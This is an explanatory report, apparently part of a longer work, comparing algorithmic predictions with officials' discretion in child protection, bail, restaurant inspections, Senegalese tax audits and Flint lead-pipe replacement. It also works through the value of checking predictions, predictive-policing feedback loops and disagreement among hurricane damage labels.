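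Both trials compare staff who have a score with staff who do not. They are good evidence against rejecting such tools, but neither had a group in which the algorithm decided alone, so they can't directly show what human judgement adds. Grimon and Mills estimated its effect from their data and concluded that staff with the score would probably have done better than the score alone. They could not test this because letting an algorithm decide was neither legal nor practical.

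### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Research on bail decisions measures the quality of overrides more directly, and the results are much worse for the people making them. In many American courts, an algorithm recommends whether to release a defendant before trial, and the judge may disagree. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

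Overriding an algorithm at random can look prudent. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants, 10 of whom would miss their court date, and a judge jails 10 of the 100 anyway. If the judge has no useful extra information, on average one of the jailed defendants would have missed court and nine would have turned up, but the judge will never find out that those nine would have appeared. Researchers can't observe what jailed defendants would have done either, so Angelova and colleagues had to develop new statistical methods to estimate it.

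The findings about judges are consistent with those from Allegheny. The screeners were making up for information that the tool had lost, while the judges were disagreeing with a forecast that, as far as anyone has reported, the algorithm had calculated correctly. Grove and Meehl's evidence suggests that people would do well at the first task and badly at the second. The studies also used different standards. The researchers in Allegheny mostly compared staff decisions with the corrected score, whereas Angelova and colleagues compared judges' decisions with what defendants did. If somebody compared the Allegheny screeners' overrides of a working tool with actual outcomes, some might look no better than the judges'.

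The 10% are important too, because an agency that banned overrides would lose the good ones. An agency that allows overrides needs to keep records to find out who is making them.

### Whether human oversight gives false assurance

For *From Satisficing to Artificing* (2021), Thea Snow interviewed frontline officials about how they used algorithmic tools. Most often they described combining the tool with their own judgement. Ignoring it came second, and deferring to it was rare. This is consistent with what the Allegheny and Colorado staff did. The interviews are weaker evidence than the records of those staff, because people may not know how much a score sways them, and few professionals would tell an interviewer that they defer to a tool.

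Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher who studies algorithms and public policy, is sceptical of relying on staff to catch an algorithm's errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. By assuming that they can, he argued, the policies make governments feel safe adopting faulty tools and shift the blame for failures onto frontline staff. He would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its form of oversight works, before it starts.

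The first objection is too sweeping for child protection. Staff in Allegheny made up for a serious fault without knowing that it existed, and Snow found no sign in interviews that blind deference is the usual problem. But the objection fits the judges well, and the 41 mistaken flags are weak evidence that screeners may also be less careful when the system makes one choice easier than the other.

His second objection is stronger, and the Allegheny case partly supports it. For two and a half years, trained screeners reviewed every score with the correct records in front of them and never learned that the scores were wrong. They dealt with one family at a time, and a single low score is rarely surprising enough to suggest a broken database query. Their sensible decisions may even have made the fault harder to notice. An automatic comparison of the model's inputs with the stored records could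 have found the fault within weeks. To its credit, the county took the unusual step of letting researchers publish what had happened.

Having a person involved is therefore poor evidence that a tool is safe, even when that person does the job well. Green reasonably asks for evidence in advance, though an agency can't always provide all of it. The Colorado researchers learned how staff would use the score only by letting them use it on real cases, and random assignment made the results informative.

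### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. Organisations that use these systems must provide competent human oversight (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now*, 2026).

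Article 14 applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, and the uses listed in Annex III, such as certain systems for hiring, education, public benefits, policing and the courts. Annex III does not name child-protection screening, so whether a tool like Allegheny's counted as high-risk would depend on how regulators read the entries on public services. A locust map would almost certainly not count as high-risk.

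An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement. In the flight experiments, teaching people about the bias reduced commission errors but did not reduce omission errors, and the Allegheny fault mostly produced missing alerts, which can lead to omission errors. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure whether the people overseeing a system catch its mistakes. An agency could do that before December 2027 by recording every override and the reason for it, following up on what happened to the people concerned, and checking each month that the model's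 inputs match the files.

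## Restaurant inspections, tax audits and lead pipes: models tested against officials' choices

Restaurant inspectors, tax auditors and crews digging for lead pipes get a fairly clear answer at each place they check, so researchers can compare the results at places selected by a model with the results at places chosen by officials. These workers don't learn about the places they skip, just as child-welfare staff seldom find out whether a family they left alone needed a visit.

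Models outperformed officials in some cases but not in others. In Boston, inspectors skipped most of the restaurants that a simple formula had picked, and the skipped restaurants were probably dirtier than the ones the inspectors preferred. Tax inspectors in Senegal chose better cases than an algorithm did. In Flint, Michigan, the share of excavations that found lead pipes fell from about 70% to 15% after a contractor stopped using a model, although the model was only partly responsible for the higher figure.

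### Boston's restaurant inspectors

Boston's health inspectors were supposed to visit every restaurant at least twice a year, but they had time to reach only 40% of them. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023) evaluated a trial in February and March 2016 of three ways to choose which restaurants to inspect. An earlier draft with the same title (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022) gives most of the detail.

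For the first ranking, each inspector listed restaurants in the order he or she intended to visit them. The second used the average number of violations found at each restaurant in past inspections, which is simple enough to calculate by hand. The third came from a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. It used past inspections, as well as reviews and business details from Yelp. The city had obtained the model through a prize contest, which Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues describe in *Crowdsourcing City Government*. The contest tested entries on inspections that took place after contestants had submitted their models.

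The city combined the top restaurants from all three rankings into one randomly ordered list and asked inspectors to work down it. It told them that some of the names came from data but didn't mention an algorithm, so algorithm aversion is unlikely to explain what they did next. Inspectors gave 1 point for a minor violation, 2 for a critical one and 5 for one that could directly cause food poisoning, such as poor refrigeration.

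The lists named 1,042 restaurants, far too many for the inspectors, who visited 361. The table covers the 280 visited restaurants that at least one method had ranked in its top 20.

| Who ranked the restaurant in the top 20 | Restaurants ranked | Inspected | Average violation points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors only | 293 | 171 (58%) | 6.8 |
| Simple formula only | 97 | 28 (29%) | 11.7 |
| Yelp model only | 108 | 29 (27%) | 11.8 |
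| More than one method | 176 | 52 (30%) | 14.5 |

Inspectors had to skip most of the selected restaurants, but they were twice as likely to visit one that only they had picked as one that only a computer had picked. The restaurants picked by more than one method turned out to be the worst, yet inspectors skipped 70% of them.

The 280 inspections averaged 9.2 points. If all of them had been at restaurants picked by at least one of the computer methods, the average would have been about 13.0, or 41% higher. This assumes that the computer-picked restaurants the inspectors skipped were as dirty as the ones they visited, which nobody knows. But the computer's advantage would disappear only if that assumption were badly wrong. Inspectors visited 57 of the 205 restaurants that only a computer had picked, and found an average of 11.8 points. The other 148 would have to average less than 4.9 points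 for the computer's picks to be no dirtier overall than the inspectors' own.

The Yelp data had little detectable benefit, but with so few inspections, the true difference between the two computer methods could be as much as 4 points either way.

### What the inspectors gained by departing from the list

Finding violations was the department's main aim, but an inspector might reasonably give up some violations for a shorter drive. Distance was the reason inspectors most often gave afterwards for departing from the recommendations. Glaeser and colleagues found, however, that an uninspected restaurant from the computer rankings was often closer than the one the inspector went to next. The restaurants inspectors picked had gone slightly longer since their last inspection, 181 days on average compared with 165 for the formula's picks and 153 for the Yelp model's, but the differences could easily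 be due to chance. The inspectors also did not choose restaurants with more serious violations or more customer reviews. Kim and colleagues conclude that inspectors departed from the recommendations partly to serve other aims, but did not do substantially better on those aims overall.

More likely, the inspectors trusted their own rules of thumb. People involved in the trial said inspectors regarded older businesses, chains and seafood restaurants as likely offenders. The restaurants inspectors ranked highly had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 3.2 for the formula's picks and 1.7 for the Yelp model's. These rules may have helped when inspectors had nothing better, but the department's own records predicted violations more accurately.

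The size of the advantage depends on how researchers count restaurants that appear in several rankings. In the 2022 draft, restaurants picked only by a computer had 72% to 74% more violation points than those picked only by inspectors. In *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms*, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2019) counted each restaurant once under every method that had ranked it, and the advantage was 49% to 55%.

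A city could still have good reasons not to follow the formula strictly. A restaurant with a bad record may just have had a tough inspector. The 2019 draft also found that both computer methods were more likely to pick restaurants serving ethnic cuisine, which some inspection departments consider unfair. And the trial lasted only eight weeks, while restaurants with good records might become less careful if the formula stayed in use for years.

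Boston experimented with targeting for a few more years and then went back to its old system. This seems to be common. For the 2022 draft, the researchers interviewed officials in 29 inspection departments, all of which left the final choice to inspectors. In one department that offered algorithmic recommendations, 39% of the 36 inspectors had never used them. One manager defended discretion by saying that restaurants near a baseball stadium need more attention as the season approaches. Inspectors may know things like this that a formula leaves out, but the manager could also have added the baseball season to the formula.

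### Tax audits in Senegal

Senegal's tax administration, like Boston's health department, has too few staff to examine everyone. Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, had tax inspectors select half of a year's audits and a transparent risk-scoring algorithm select the other half. The researchers had tax returns and records of imports and exports, government payments to firms, and sales reported by firms' customers and suppliers, according to Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues' *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (2026). Such records can show, for instance, that a firm declared less income than the government alone paid it.

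The algorithm did worse on almost every measure. Inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits it selected, and those audits detected 47% less evasion. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption, although reducing corruption is a common argument for taking the choice away from officials. The researchers estimate that even a machine-learning model would have increased detected evasion only moderately. They say the results are consistent with the inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data.

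The algorithm's disadvantage may come partly from audits that inspectors never did. Suppose they completed 60% of the audits they had selected and 43% of those the algorithm had selected (the rates are illustrative, but the 17-point gap is real). If every completed audit found the same amount and uncompleted audits counted as zero, the algorithm's half would detect 28% less. For the shortfall to reach 47%, each of the algorithm's completed audits would also have to find about 26% less. So how the inspectors treated the algorithm's cases could matter as much as how well it chose them.

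Inspectors may have had good reasons to leave those cases alone, such as knowing that a firm had closed, or they may have put less effort into cases they hadn't chosen. Brockmeyer reported in a 2024 abstract that differences in the firms' recorded characteristics could not explain the gap, which is consistent with either explanation. Researchers could test the two explanations by giving inspectors a mixed list of cases without revealing who had selected each one, though inspectors would probably recognise some of their own.

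The inspectors also chose bigger firms, with 50% to 80% more revenue than the algorithm's selections, according to the January 2022 draft of *How to Target Enforcement at Scale*, an earlier version of the study. Large firms have more money to hide, so size alone could account for some of the extra evasion. Choosing large firms would still be good judgement if the aim was to raise revenue, but an algorithm could easily do the same by ranking firms by the amount at stake as well as the risk of cheating.

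The estimates have changed a lot between versions. Brockmeyer's 2024 abstract reported that the two methods detected similar amounts of evasion and that the algorithm's audits were faster and needed less manpower. An earlier abstract of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* reported an 89% shortfall, which the researchers later revised to 47%. In January 2026 Reyes Retana and Smith reran the code for the World Bank and reproduced every result in the main part of the paper. That makes a computing error unlikely, but it doesn't show which way of counting evasion is best. The gap in completion is better established, since the 2021 draft of *How to Target Enforcement at Scale* already reported that inspectors started and finished the algorithm's audits less often.

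In another experiment in Senegal, however, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, found that an algorithm valued property for taxation better than officials did. The researchers attribute the officials' poorer performance to limited knowledge, not to collusion with taxpayers. The results of the two experiments may differ because firms can hide income more easily than owners can hide a house.

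### Finding lead pipes in Flint

In April 2014 Flint began taking its drinking water from a local river without treating it properly. The water corroded the service lines that connect homes to the water main, and lead from these pipes contaminated the supply. State and federal governments later provided more than $125 million to replace the pipes, but nobody knew which homes had lead ones. Officials found more than 100,000 old index cards in the water department's basement, along with hand-marked maps. These records were often wrong. When crews checked, about a quarter of the homes listed as having copper pipes had some lead or galvanized steel, which the city also had to replace.

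Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues (2018), in *ActiveRemediation*, describe the model they built to help. It works in a cycle.

1. The model estimates the chance that each home has a hazardous pipe, from the home's age, value and location, the old records, water tests and the results of earlier digs. A second calculation adjusts the estimates by neighbourhood, and where crews have dug very little, it keeps them close to the city average.
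2. Inspectors check a selection of homes, with preference for those the model is least sure about.
3. Replacement crews go to the homes with the highest estimated chance of a hazardous pipe.
4. The researchers add everything the inspectors and crews found to the data and run the model again.

The second step matters because the homes excavated first were not representative of the city. Officials had chosen homes with high lead levels in the water, or with pregnant women or small children, and by late September 2016 crews had found lead at 165 out of 171. A model trained only on those homes would have had hardly any examples of safe pipes. Inspectors therefore used trucks that loosen soil with a jet of water and suck it up, which exposes a pipe for as little as $250, compared with $2,500 or more for a full excavation. City officials let the researchers, who used some of the inspections to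 take a representative sample of homes, decide where to send the trucks.

Abernethy and colleagues tested the model on 1,606 homes that were left out of its training data and whose pipes crews had already seen. It classified 91.6% correctly. It identified 97% of the hazardous pipes but also marked about 27% of the safe ones as hazardous. (One passage in the paper swaps the two error rates, but only this version fits the paper's other figures.) About 77% of the homes in the data had hazardous pipes, so about 92% of the homes the model flagged had them. In the whole city, only about half of homes had hazardous pipes, according to BlueConduit, the model developers' company. With the same error rates, about 78% of the homes flagged there would have them.

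### The digs of 2018

Crews in Flint dug at 8,833 homes in 2017 and replaced hazardous pipes at 6,228, or about 70%, according to MLive's *Flint replaces more lead pipes using predictive model, researchers say*. The city then gave the engineering firm AECOM a $5 million contract to run the programme. By mid-December 2018, crews had dug at 10,531 more homes and found lead at 1,567, or 15%, according to Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019).

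*Getting the Lead Out* (Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, 2020) puts the cost of replacing a pipe at $5,000 and of digging up a safe one at $3,000. At those prices, the city paid about $22,000 for each hazardous pipe it replaced in 2018, compared with about $6,300 if it had found them at the 2017 rate. The 8,964 digs that found no lead would have cost about $27 million.

People disagree about why AECOM did not use the model. Webb and colleagues say that the firm had their predictions but disregarded them. According to WIRED, an AECOM manager told the city council that his team had received only a "heat map" of likely locations. Water Online (2019) reported that the firm worked instead from active water accounts, maps and the old water department cards.

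Politics also played a part. Some residents were angry that crews had checked their neighbours' pipes and not theirs. The mayor, Karen Weaver, asked AECOM to dig in every part of the city, and at every house on the blocks it selected. She also had reason to want every pipe checked because crews had exposed only a short stretch of some pipes, seen copper, and wrongly recorded the whole line as safe, as Michigan Public (2019) reported.

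### Whether the two periods are comparable

The homes where crews dug in 2017 were not comparable to those where they dug in 2018. Webb and colleagues show this by comparing the voting precincts where crews dug most in 2018 with those where the model, trained only on earlier data, predicted the most lead.

| Precinct | Digs in 2018 | Share the model expected to find hazardous pipes | Share that did |
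|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (most digs) | 417 | 14% | 0% |
| 10 | 346 | 20% | 3% |
| 48 | 318 | 35% | 35% |
| 22 | 267 | 5% | 0% |
| 9 | 217 | 23% | 5% |
| 31 (highest expected share) | 0 | 93% | no digs |
| 27 | 6 | 91% | 100% |
| 40 | 0 | 89% | no digs |
| 39 | 10 | 85% | 87% |
| 28 | 58 | 84% | 100% |

In the five precincts with the most digs, the model predicted that crews would find hazardous pipes at about 19% of the homes they excavated, and they found them at about 8%. The model overestimated the rate but correctly predicted that most digs there would find none. Crews did only 74 digs in the precincts where the model predicted the most lead, and they found hazardous pipes in nearly all of them.

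The fall from 70% to 15% therefore measures the effect of digging in different places. It is a fair basis for criticizing the decision, but it doesn't show how much better the model was than AECOM's staff at judging the same homes. Some decline was also likely whatever method AECOM used, because earlier crews had already dealt with many of the most obvious homes.

That decline should have been much smaller. In November 2017 the city's head of public works estimated that about 10,000 homes still had lead pipes. By the end of that year, crews had dug at roughly 9,600 of Flint's 55,893 parcels of land. If they had then chosen among the rest at random, they would have found lead about 22% of the time, and more often if they had avoided vacant lots. The 10,000 figure is only an estimate, but it suggests that the 2018 digs did slightly worse than chance.

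In March 2019, the settlement of a lawsuit brought by NRDC, an environmental group, required Flint to return to the model. The share of digs that found hazardous pipes then rose from 15% to 70%, according to the researchers, who have an interest in the result. The rise is still good evidence that crews could have found many more hazardous pipes in 2018. The city has since shared its inspection results with the researchers so that they can update the predictions, according to NRDC's *Flint Map Shows Progress, Reveals Where Lead Likely Remains*.

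The model deserves less credit for the good results of 2016 and 2017. Abernethy and colleagues say it influenced which homes got new pipes less than it influenced which homes inspectors checked. In a simulation using real excavation results, their full method would have cut the cost of each replacement by only 10% compared with the city's choices in those years. Officials had evidently been choosing fairly well by targeting homes likely to have lead. The big loss came when the programme stopped targeting those homes. Similarly, in Boston, a simple average of past violations seemed to do about as well as the Yelp model.

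The 2018 digs weren't all wasted if the city was eventually going to check every pipe, as the mayor wanted, because crews would have had to dig at those homes anyway. But at the 2017 rate, they would have found the same 1,567 pipes in about 2,240 digs, and thousands of other families could have had their lead pipes replaced sooner. Michigan Public reported that Eric Schwartz, one of the model's developers, supported checking every pipe and wanted to use the model to set the order. His approach seems the best answer to the residents' complaint, because even a good model will wrongly rate some homes as safe.

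### Data, local knowledge and incentives

The model in Flint and the formula in Boston had good data. Lead pipes don't move, and neighbouring houses of the same age often have the same kind of pipe, so each dig provided information about homes nearby. Boston had about nine years of inspection records. Senegal's algorithm relied on reports from firms and their trading partners, and firms that evade tax have a strong incentive to make those reports misleading.

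Officials also differed in how much they knew beyond the data. AECOM's old maps and cards were much the same records that the model already used, so the firm had little private knowledge to justify choosing differently. Boston's inspectors changed districts every two years, which prevents cosy relationships with owners but also limits how well inspectors get to know the restaurants. The Senegal researchers believe that tax inspectors had real expertise about firms. If so, an agency should expect useful overrides where officials know something relevant that isn't in the records, and should try to find out what it is. Child-protection screening staff also made up for wrong scores when they could see records that the tool had misread.

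Incentives could have influenced officials in either direction. A Boston inspector who missed a dirty restaurant might have to go back after a customer complained, but one who found a critical violation also had to arrange another inspection within 30 days. In Flint, contractors received $3,000 for digging up a copper pipe, so the city paid most of the cost of a wasted dig. The mayor had to answer to voters who could see crews working on the next street. None of the studies measured how much these pressures affected decisions.

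The three kinds of visit also differ in how reliably they reveal the truth. Fully exposing a pipe shows whether it is lead, regardless of who digs. Recorded restaurant violations depend partly on the inspector's strictness, and detected tax evasion depends heavily on how hard the auditor looks. The better results for the cases inspectors chose in Senegal could therefore reflect better choices, harder work or both.

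### What visited sites cannot show

A high success rate at the places an agency visits doesn't show that it is finding most of the problems. Suppose inspectors visit 100 of a city's 1,000 restaurants and find that 60 are dirty. The table gives two possibilities for the other 900.

| | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty restaurants among the 100 visited | 60 | 60 |
| Dirty restaurants among the 900 not visited | 20 | 300 |
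| Share of all dirty restaurants that inspectors found | 75% | 17% |
| Dirty restaurants expected in a random check of 50 unvisited ones | 1 | 17 |

The inspectors' records would look identical in both cities. Only the last row, which requires visits to places nobody suspected, would differ. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because an agency learns the true answer, or label, only for the cases it selects. For the same reason, judges can't find out whether a jailed defendant would have come to court, and locust records contain little about remote valleys.

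In Flint, digs at unrepresentative sites gave misleading estimates of how many homes had lead pipes. The first 171 digs in the autumn of 2016 suggested that 96% of homes had them, and the digs of 2018 suggested 15%. The representative inspections put the share at about half. That sample was also incomplete, because the trucks couldn't dig through pavement and failed at 20% to 25% of the homes where they were tried.

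Statistical methods can't entirely replace such visits. Abernethy and colleagues knew that their excavated homes were not typical, so they also tested their method on a simulated city of homes where nobody had dug. They guessed what pipes those homes had from similar homes that crews had excavated. The results were nearly the same, which is mildly reassuring, but if the excavated homes were misleading, the guesses would be too.

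As with locust surveys, retraining a model only on data from the places it selected leaves the old gaps in its data. In Flint, inspecting uncertain homes reduced this problem, but a model can also assign high confidence to wrong predictions, so some visits should be completely random. According to the 2022 draft of the Senegal study, the researchers selected 10% of the audits at random. Such audits let an agency estimate how much evasion both the inspectors and the algorithm are missing, as long as the inspectors carry them out.

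Boston came close to having such a check. Its lists were in random order, so the first few names on each were a fair sample of all three methods' picks. Each inspector made about five visits in each of the four periods. Requiring them to start each period with the first two names on the list would have given the city a fair comparison of the three methods and left inspectors free to choose the rest. Adding a few names drawn from restaurants that no method had ranked highly would have shown what all three were missing.

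## How much to check before treating: a worked budget

An agency that pays to check a prediction has less money left to act on it. Whether a check is worthwhile depends mainly on its cost, the cost of treatment and how often the model's flags are right. An invented example shows how these combine.

A pest-control agency looks after 1,000 areas, 50 of them infested. Its model flags 40 of the infested areas (80%) and 95 of the 950 clean ones (10%). That makes 135 flags with a precision of 40/135, or about 30%. Treating an area costs 10 units, a field survey costs 1, and the agency has 500 units for the season. (The ratio is realistic: in Flint, exposing a pipe could cost as little as a tenth of a full excavation.)

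If the agency treats flagged areas without checking them first, it can treat 50, about 15 of which will be infested. If it surveys all 135 flagged areas first, it has 365 units left, enough to treat 36 areas, all infested.

| What the agency does with 500 units | Surveys | Treatments | Infested areas treated, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats areas at random | 0 | 50 | 2.5 |
| Treats flagged areas unchecked | 0 | 50 | 15 |
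| Ignores the model, surveys areas at random and treats the infested ones | 333 | 17 | 17 |
| Surveys every flagged area, then treats | 135 | 36 | 36 |
| Surveys flagged areas one by one and treats each infestation on finding it | 126 | 37 | 37 |

Surveys alone do slightly better here than the model alone. Using both reaches more than twice as many infested areas as using either one.

### When a survey pays for itself

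Call the cost of treatment T, the cost of a survey c and the precision p. An agency that treats unchecked needs 1/p treatments on average to reach one infested area, which costs T/p, or about 34 units in the example. If it surveys first, it needs 1/p surveys and one treatment, which cost c/p + T, or about 13 units. Checking is therefore cheaper when

c/p + T < T/p

Multiplying both sides by p and rearranging gives the rule:

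c < T(1 − p)

The right-hand side is the cost of a treatment multiplied by the chance that a survey will show it to be unnecessary. In the example it is 10 × 0.70, or about 7 units, far more than the 1 unit a survey costs. Surveys would cost more than they save only if precision rose above 90%. If the model gives a probability for each area, the agency can apply the rule to each flagged area separately, treating one rated 95% immediately and sending a scout to one rated 40%.

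Decision theorists call this quantity the value of information, meaning how much better someone can expect to do by learning a fact before deciding. It is zero if no survey result would change the decision. For example, an agency gains nothing by surveying first if its rules require it to treat every flagged area.

The rule does not depend on the size of the budget. With 250 units instead of 500, the agency would treat about 7 infested areas without surveys and 19 with them, the same ratio as before. A manager facing cuts may dismiss the scouts to keep the aircraft flying, which in this example would more than halve the number of infested areas the agency treats.

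### What delay costs

Checking takes time, and some targets will not wait. Suppose that a fraction d of the confirmed infestations have moved on by the time the crew arrives, and that the agency has already paid for those treatments. Each useful treatment then costs (c/p + T)/(1 − d). That is still less than T/p when

1 − d > c/T + p

In the example, c/T + p is 0.1 + 0.3, or about 0.4, so the agency can lose up to about 60% of its targets and still do better by checking. If it learns of the losses before it pays for treatment, the limit is slightly higher.

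How long the agency can spend checking depends on the pest. If 10% of the remaining infestations disappear each day, it can check for almost nine days before it would have done better to treat without checking. If 40% disappear each day, it has less than two days. Wingless locusts are closer to the first case and flying swarms to the second.

### Assumptions behind the rules

Both rules assume that a survey is always right, that treatment always works, that every infestation matters equally, and that waiting doesn't make an infestation worse. The last assumption fails badly in an epidemic, where an infected farm can infect others while vets wait for a test result, so the delay rule is too favourable to checking there.

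The rules also treat money for surveys and money for treatment as interchangeable, so an agency with idle scouts and one overbooked aircraft should survey more than the rules indicate. The only cost they include for treating a clean area is the wasted money. If the treatment also does harm worth H, such as killing a farmer's bees or, in an extreme case, a healthy herd, the first rule becomes c < (T + H)(1 − p), and checking is worthwhile in more cases.

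### Surveys in unflagged areas

The model in the example misses 10 infestations among the 865 areas it did not flag. Finding one takes 86.5 surveys on average, so each would cost about 97 units to find and treat, seven times as much as one in a flagged area. An agency that cared only about this season's infestations would spend its whole 500 units on flagged areas.

If the agency spent its whole budget on flagged areas, it would never learn how many infestations the model missed. Setting aside 50 units to survey randomly chosen unflagged areas would cut the number of flagged infestations treated from 37 to about 34. One season of surveys would provide little evidence, because if the model missed 10 infestations, there is a 55% chance that 50 surveys would find none of them. If it missed 40, that chance would be only 9%. After a few seasons, the agency could tell whether the model was missing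 few infestations or many.

The mistakes the agency does see can also mislead anyone trying to improve the model. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) tests AI agents that revise their own procedures for credit checks. In its set-up, analysts review every flagged case but only 5% of the cleared ones, so the errors available to learn from are almost all false alarms. With the same review rates, the pest-control agency would find 95 false alarms and, on average, 0.5 missed infestations. A developer working from that record would probably make the model flag less often, and it would then miss more infestations.

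The US Internal Revenue Service faces the same conflict when it selects tax returns to audit. It wants to recover as much money as possible but also needs to estimate accurately how much tax people fail to pay. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), based on the agency's audit data, combines both aims in one selection method. The method recovers a comparable amount of money and gives an unbiased estimate, but with a larger random error. An agency can choose how much revenue to give up for a more precise estimate.

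### How a model's errors reinforce themselves

Retraining a model only on what crews find at flagged places leaves the old gaps in its data, as with locusts and lead pipes. It can also create a feedback loop in which errors grow, because each version sends crews back to the places the last one flagged. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of how predictions change what they predict, warns that the effects may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time.

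*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) works out the mathematics for police patrols. Its model has one officer, two areas and an urn of balls, red for area A and black for area B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The mix of balls is the model's current estimate of where crime happens.

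If both areas have the same crime rate, the mix of balls settles in proportions that depend on the starting balls and on luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely in the long run, and the officer never learns that the areas are alike. If a patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, the share of patrols going to B approaches 100%, although it should be 52% if patrols are meant to match crime.

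Reports from the public weaken the feedback loop because they come in regardless of where officers are. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn model with estimates of drug use in the two areas of Oakland, California, that had the most recorded drug crime. The first area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but it ended up with all of them when the model counted only what officers discovered. If public reports count equally with discoveries, the researchers' formula gives that area about 60%. However, when they simulated PredPol, a commercial program that some police forces used, it remained prone to runaway feedback even with many public reports.

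The formula assumes that people report crime at its true rate everywhere, and they probably don't. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) summarises a simulation of Bogotá in which districts where victims reported fewer crimes got fewer predicted hot spots, whatever their actual crime rate. A locust agency that relied on herders' phone calls would have the same problem in valleys without a phone signal.

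As a remedy, Ensign and colleagues propose giving each find less weight the more often crews visit the place. Suppose crews make 90 visits to one valley and 10 to another, and find locusts on a tenth of visits to each. They record nine finds in the first valley and one in the second. Discarding 90% of the finds from the first and 10% of those from the second leaves an average of 0.9 each, which correctly reflects the valleys' equal rates of finds per visit. Survey statisticians have long used the same principle to correct for unequal sampling.

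An agency that records visits that find nothing can do this even more simply by dividing finds by visits. The urn goes wrong partly because it omits patrols that discover nothing. But weighting cannot correct for a valley that crews never visit.

Later work suggests that abandoning the model would not end the problem. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and compared predictive policing with traditional hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes. Both methods produced feedback loops. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate on average, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some versions of the simulation, the extra patrols went to mainly White neighbourhoods, the opposite of what an earlier study of Oakland found.

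The loop is well established in theory and in simulations, but there is less evidence from real patrols, and nobody has shown how strong it is in practice. Semsar and colleagues describe a randomised trial in Los Angeles in which the racial pattern of arrests did not differ significantly between days when analysts chose the hot spots and days when an algorithm did. The trial did not examine where patrols would concentrate after years of using the algorithm.

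### Surveys that make mistakes

The worked budget assumed a perfect survey. Suppose instead that a survey detects a share s of real infestations and wrongly reports one in a share f of clean areas. The agency now misses some infestations it has surveyed and treats some clean areas it believes are infested. Repeating the earlier calculation with these errors gives

c < T(1 − p)(s − f)

A survey that detects 80% of infestations and raises false alarms in 10% of clean areas is worth up to 4.9 units, compared with 7 for a perfect survey. With such surveys, the 500 units would reach about 29 infested areas. Perfect surveys would raise that to 37, while treating without checking would reach about half as many as the imperfect surveys. When the detection rate s equals the false-alarm rate f, a survey gives no information about which areas are infested, so it is worth nothing.

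The same survey would give badly misleading results in unflagged areas, where infestations are rare. If the agency surveyed all 865, it would report about 94 infestations, of which only 8 would be real. It might then discard a good model because it seemed to have missed so many. A second visit to each reported infestation would remove about nine in ten of the false ones, as long as the errors on the two visits are independent.

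Like a second rainfall model in Malawi, a survey is of little use if it makes the same mistakes as the model it is meant to check, for instance because both rely on the same satellite image.

### Disagreement between building-damage maps

After a hurricane, officials need to know quickly which buildings are damaged, and they increasingly rely on labels that people or software assign from aerial images. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini and Perali, 2025) describes a system that labelled drone images during the response to Hurricanes Debby and Helene. Drone teams at recent disasters had delivered 47 to 369 gigabytes of images a day, more than experts on the scene could interpret. The developers trained the system on 21,716 building labels, so its quality depends on whether those labels are right.

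Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Now you see it, Now you don't*, tested how well such labels agree. They compared labels that people had assigned from drone and satellite images of the same 15,814 buildings after Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey, using the same damage scale. Some buildings appeared in several satellite images. When the researchers used the label from the satellite image closest in time to the drone flight, 32% of the labels disagreed. When they used whichever satellite label best matched the drone label, 29% still disagreed.

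Satellite labels usually showed less damage than drone labels. More than twice as many buildings had "major damage" in the drone labels as in the satellite labels. The number of destroyed buildings was similar in both, but they were not necessarily the same buildings.

Two satellite labels for the same building disagreed only 7.4% of the time, which Manzini and colleagues take as evidence that ordinary labelling mistakes cannot explain the gap between satellite and drone labels. The type of image probably does matter, but the 7.4% may understate labelling mistakes, because the final reviewers saw all the satellite images of a building together and could make the labels consistent.

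A follow-up study, *Looks Can be Deceiving* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2026), shows how much these labels depend on who checks them. It analysed 74,128 building labels from 187 people, most of them high-school students. One reviewer checked each label, and then a committee reviewed it again. The table shows how many labels the committee changed.

| Source of image | Committee's label differed from the first label | Committee's label differed after one review |
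|---|---|---|
| Drone | not known | 6.9% |
| Crewed aircraft | 25.3% | 14.1% |
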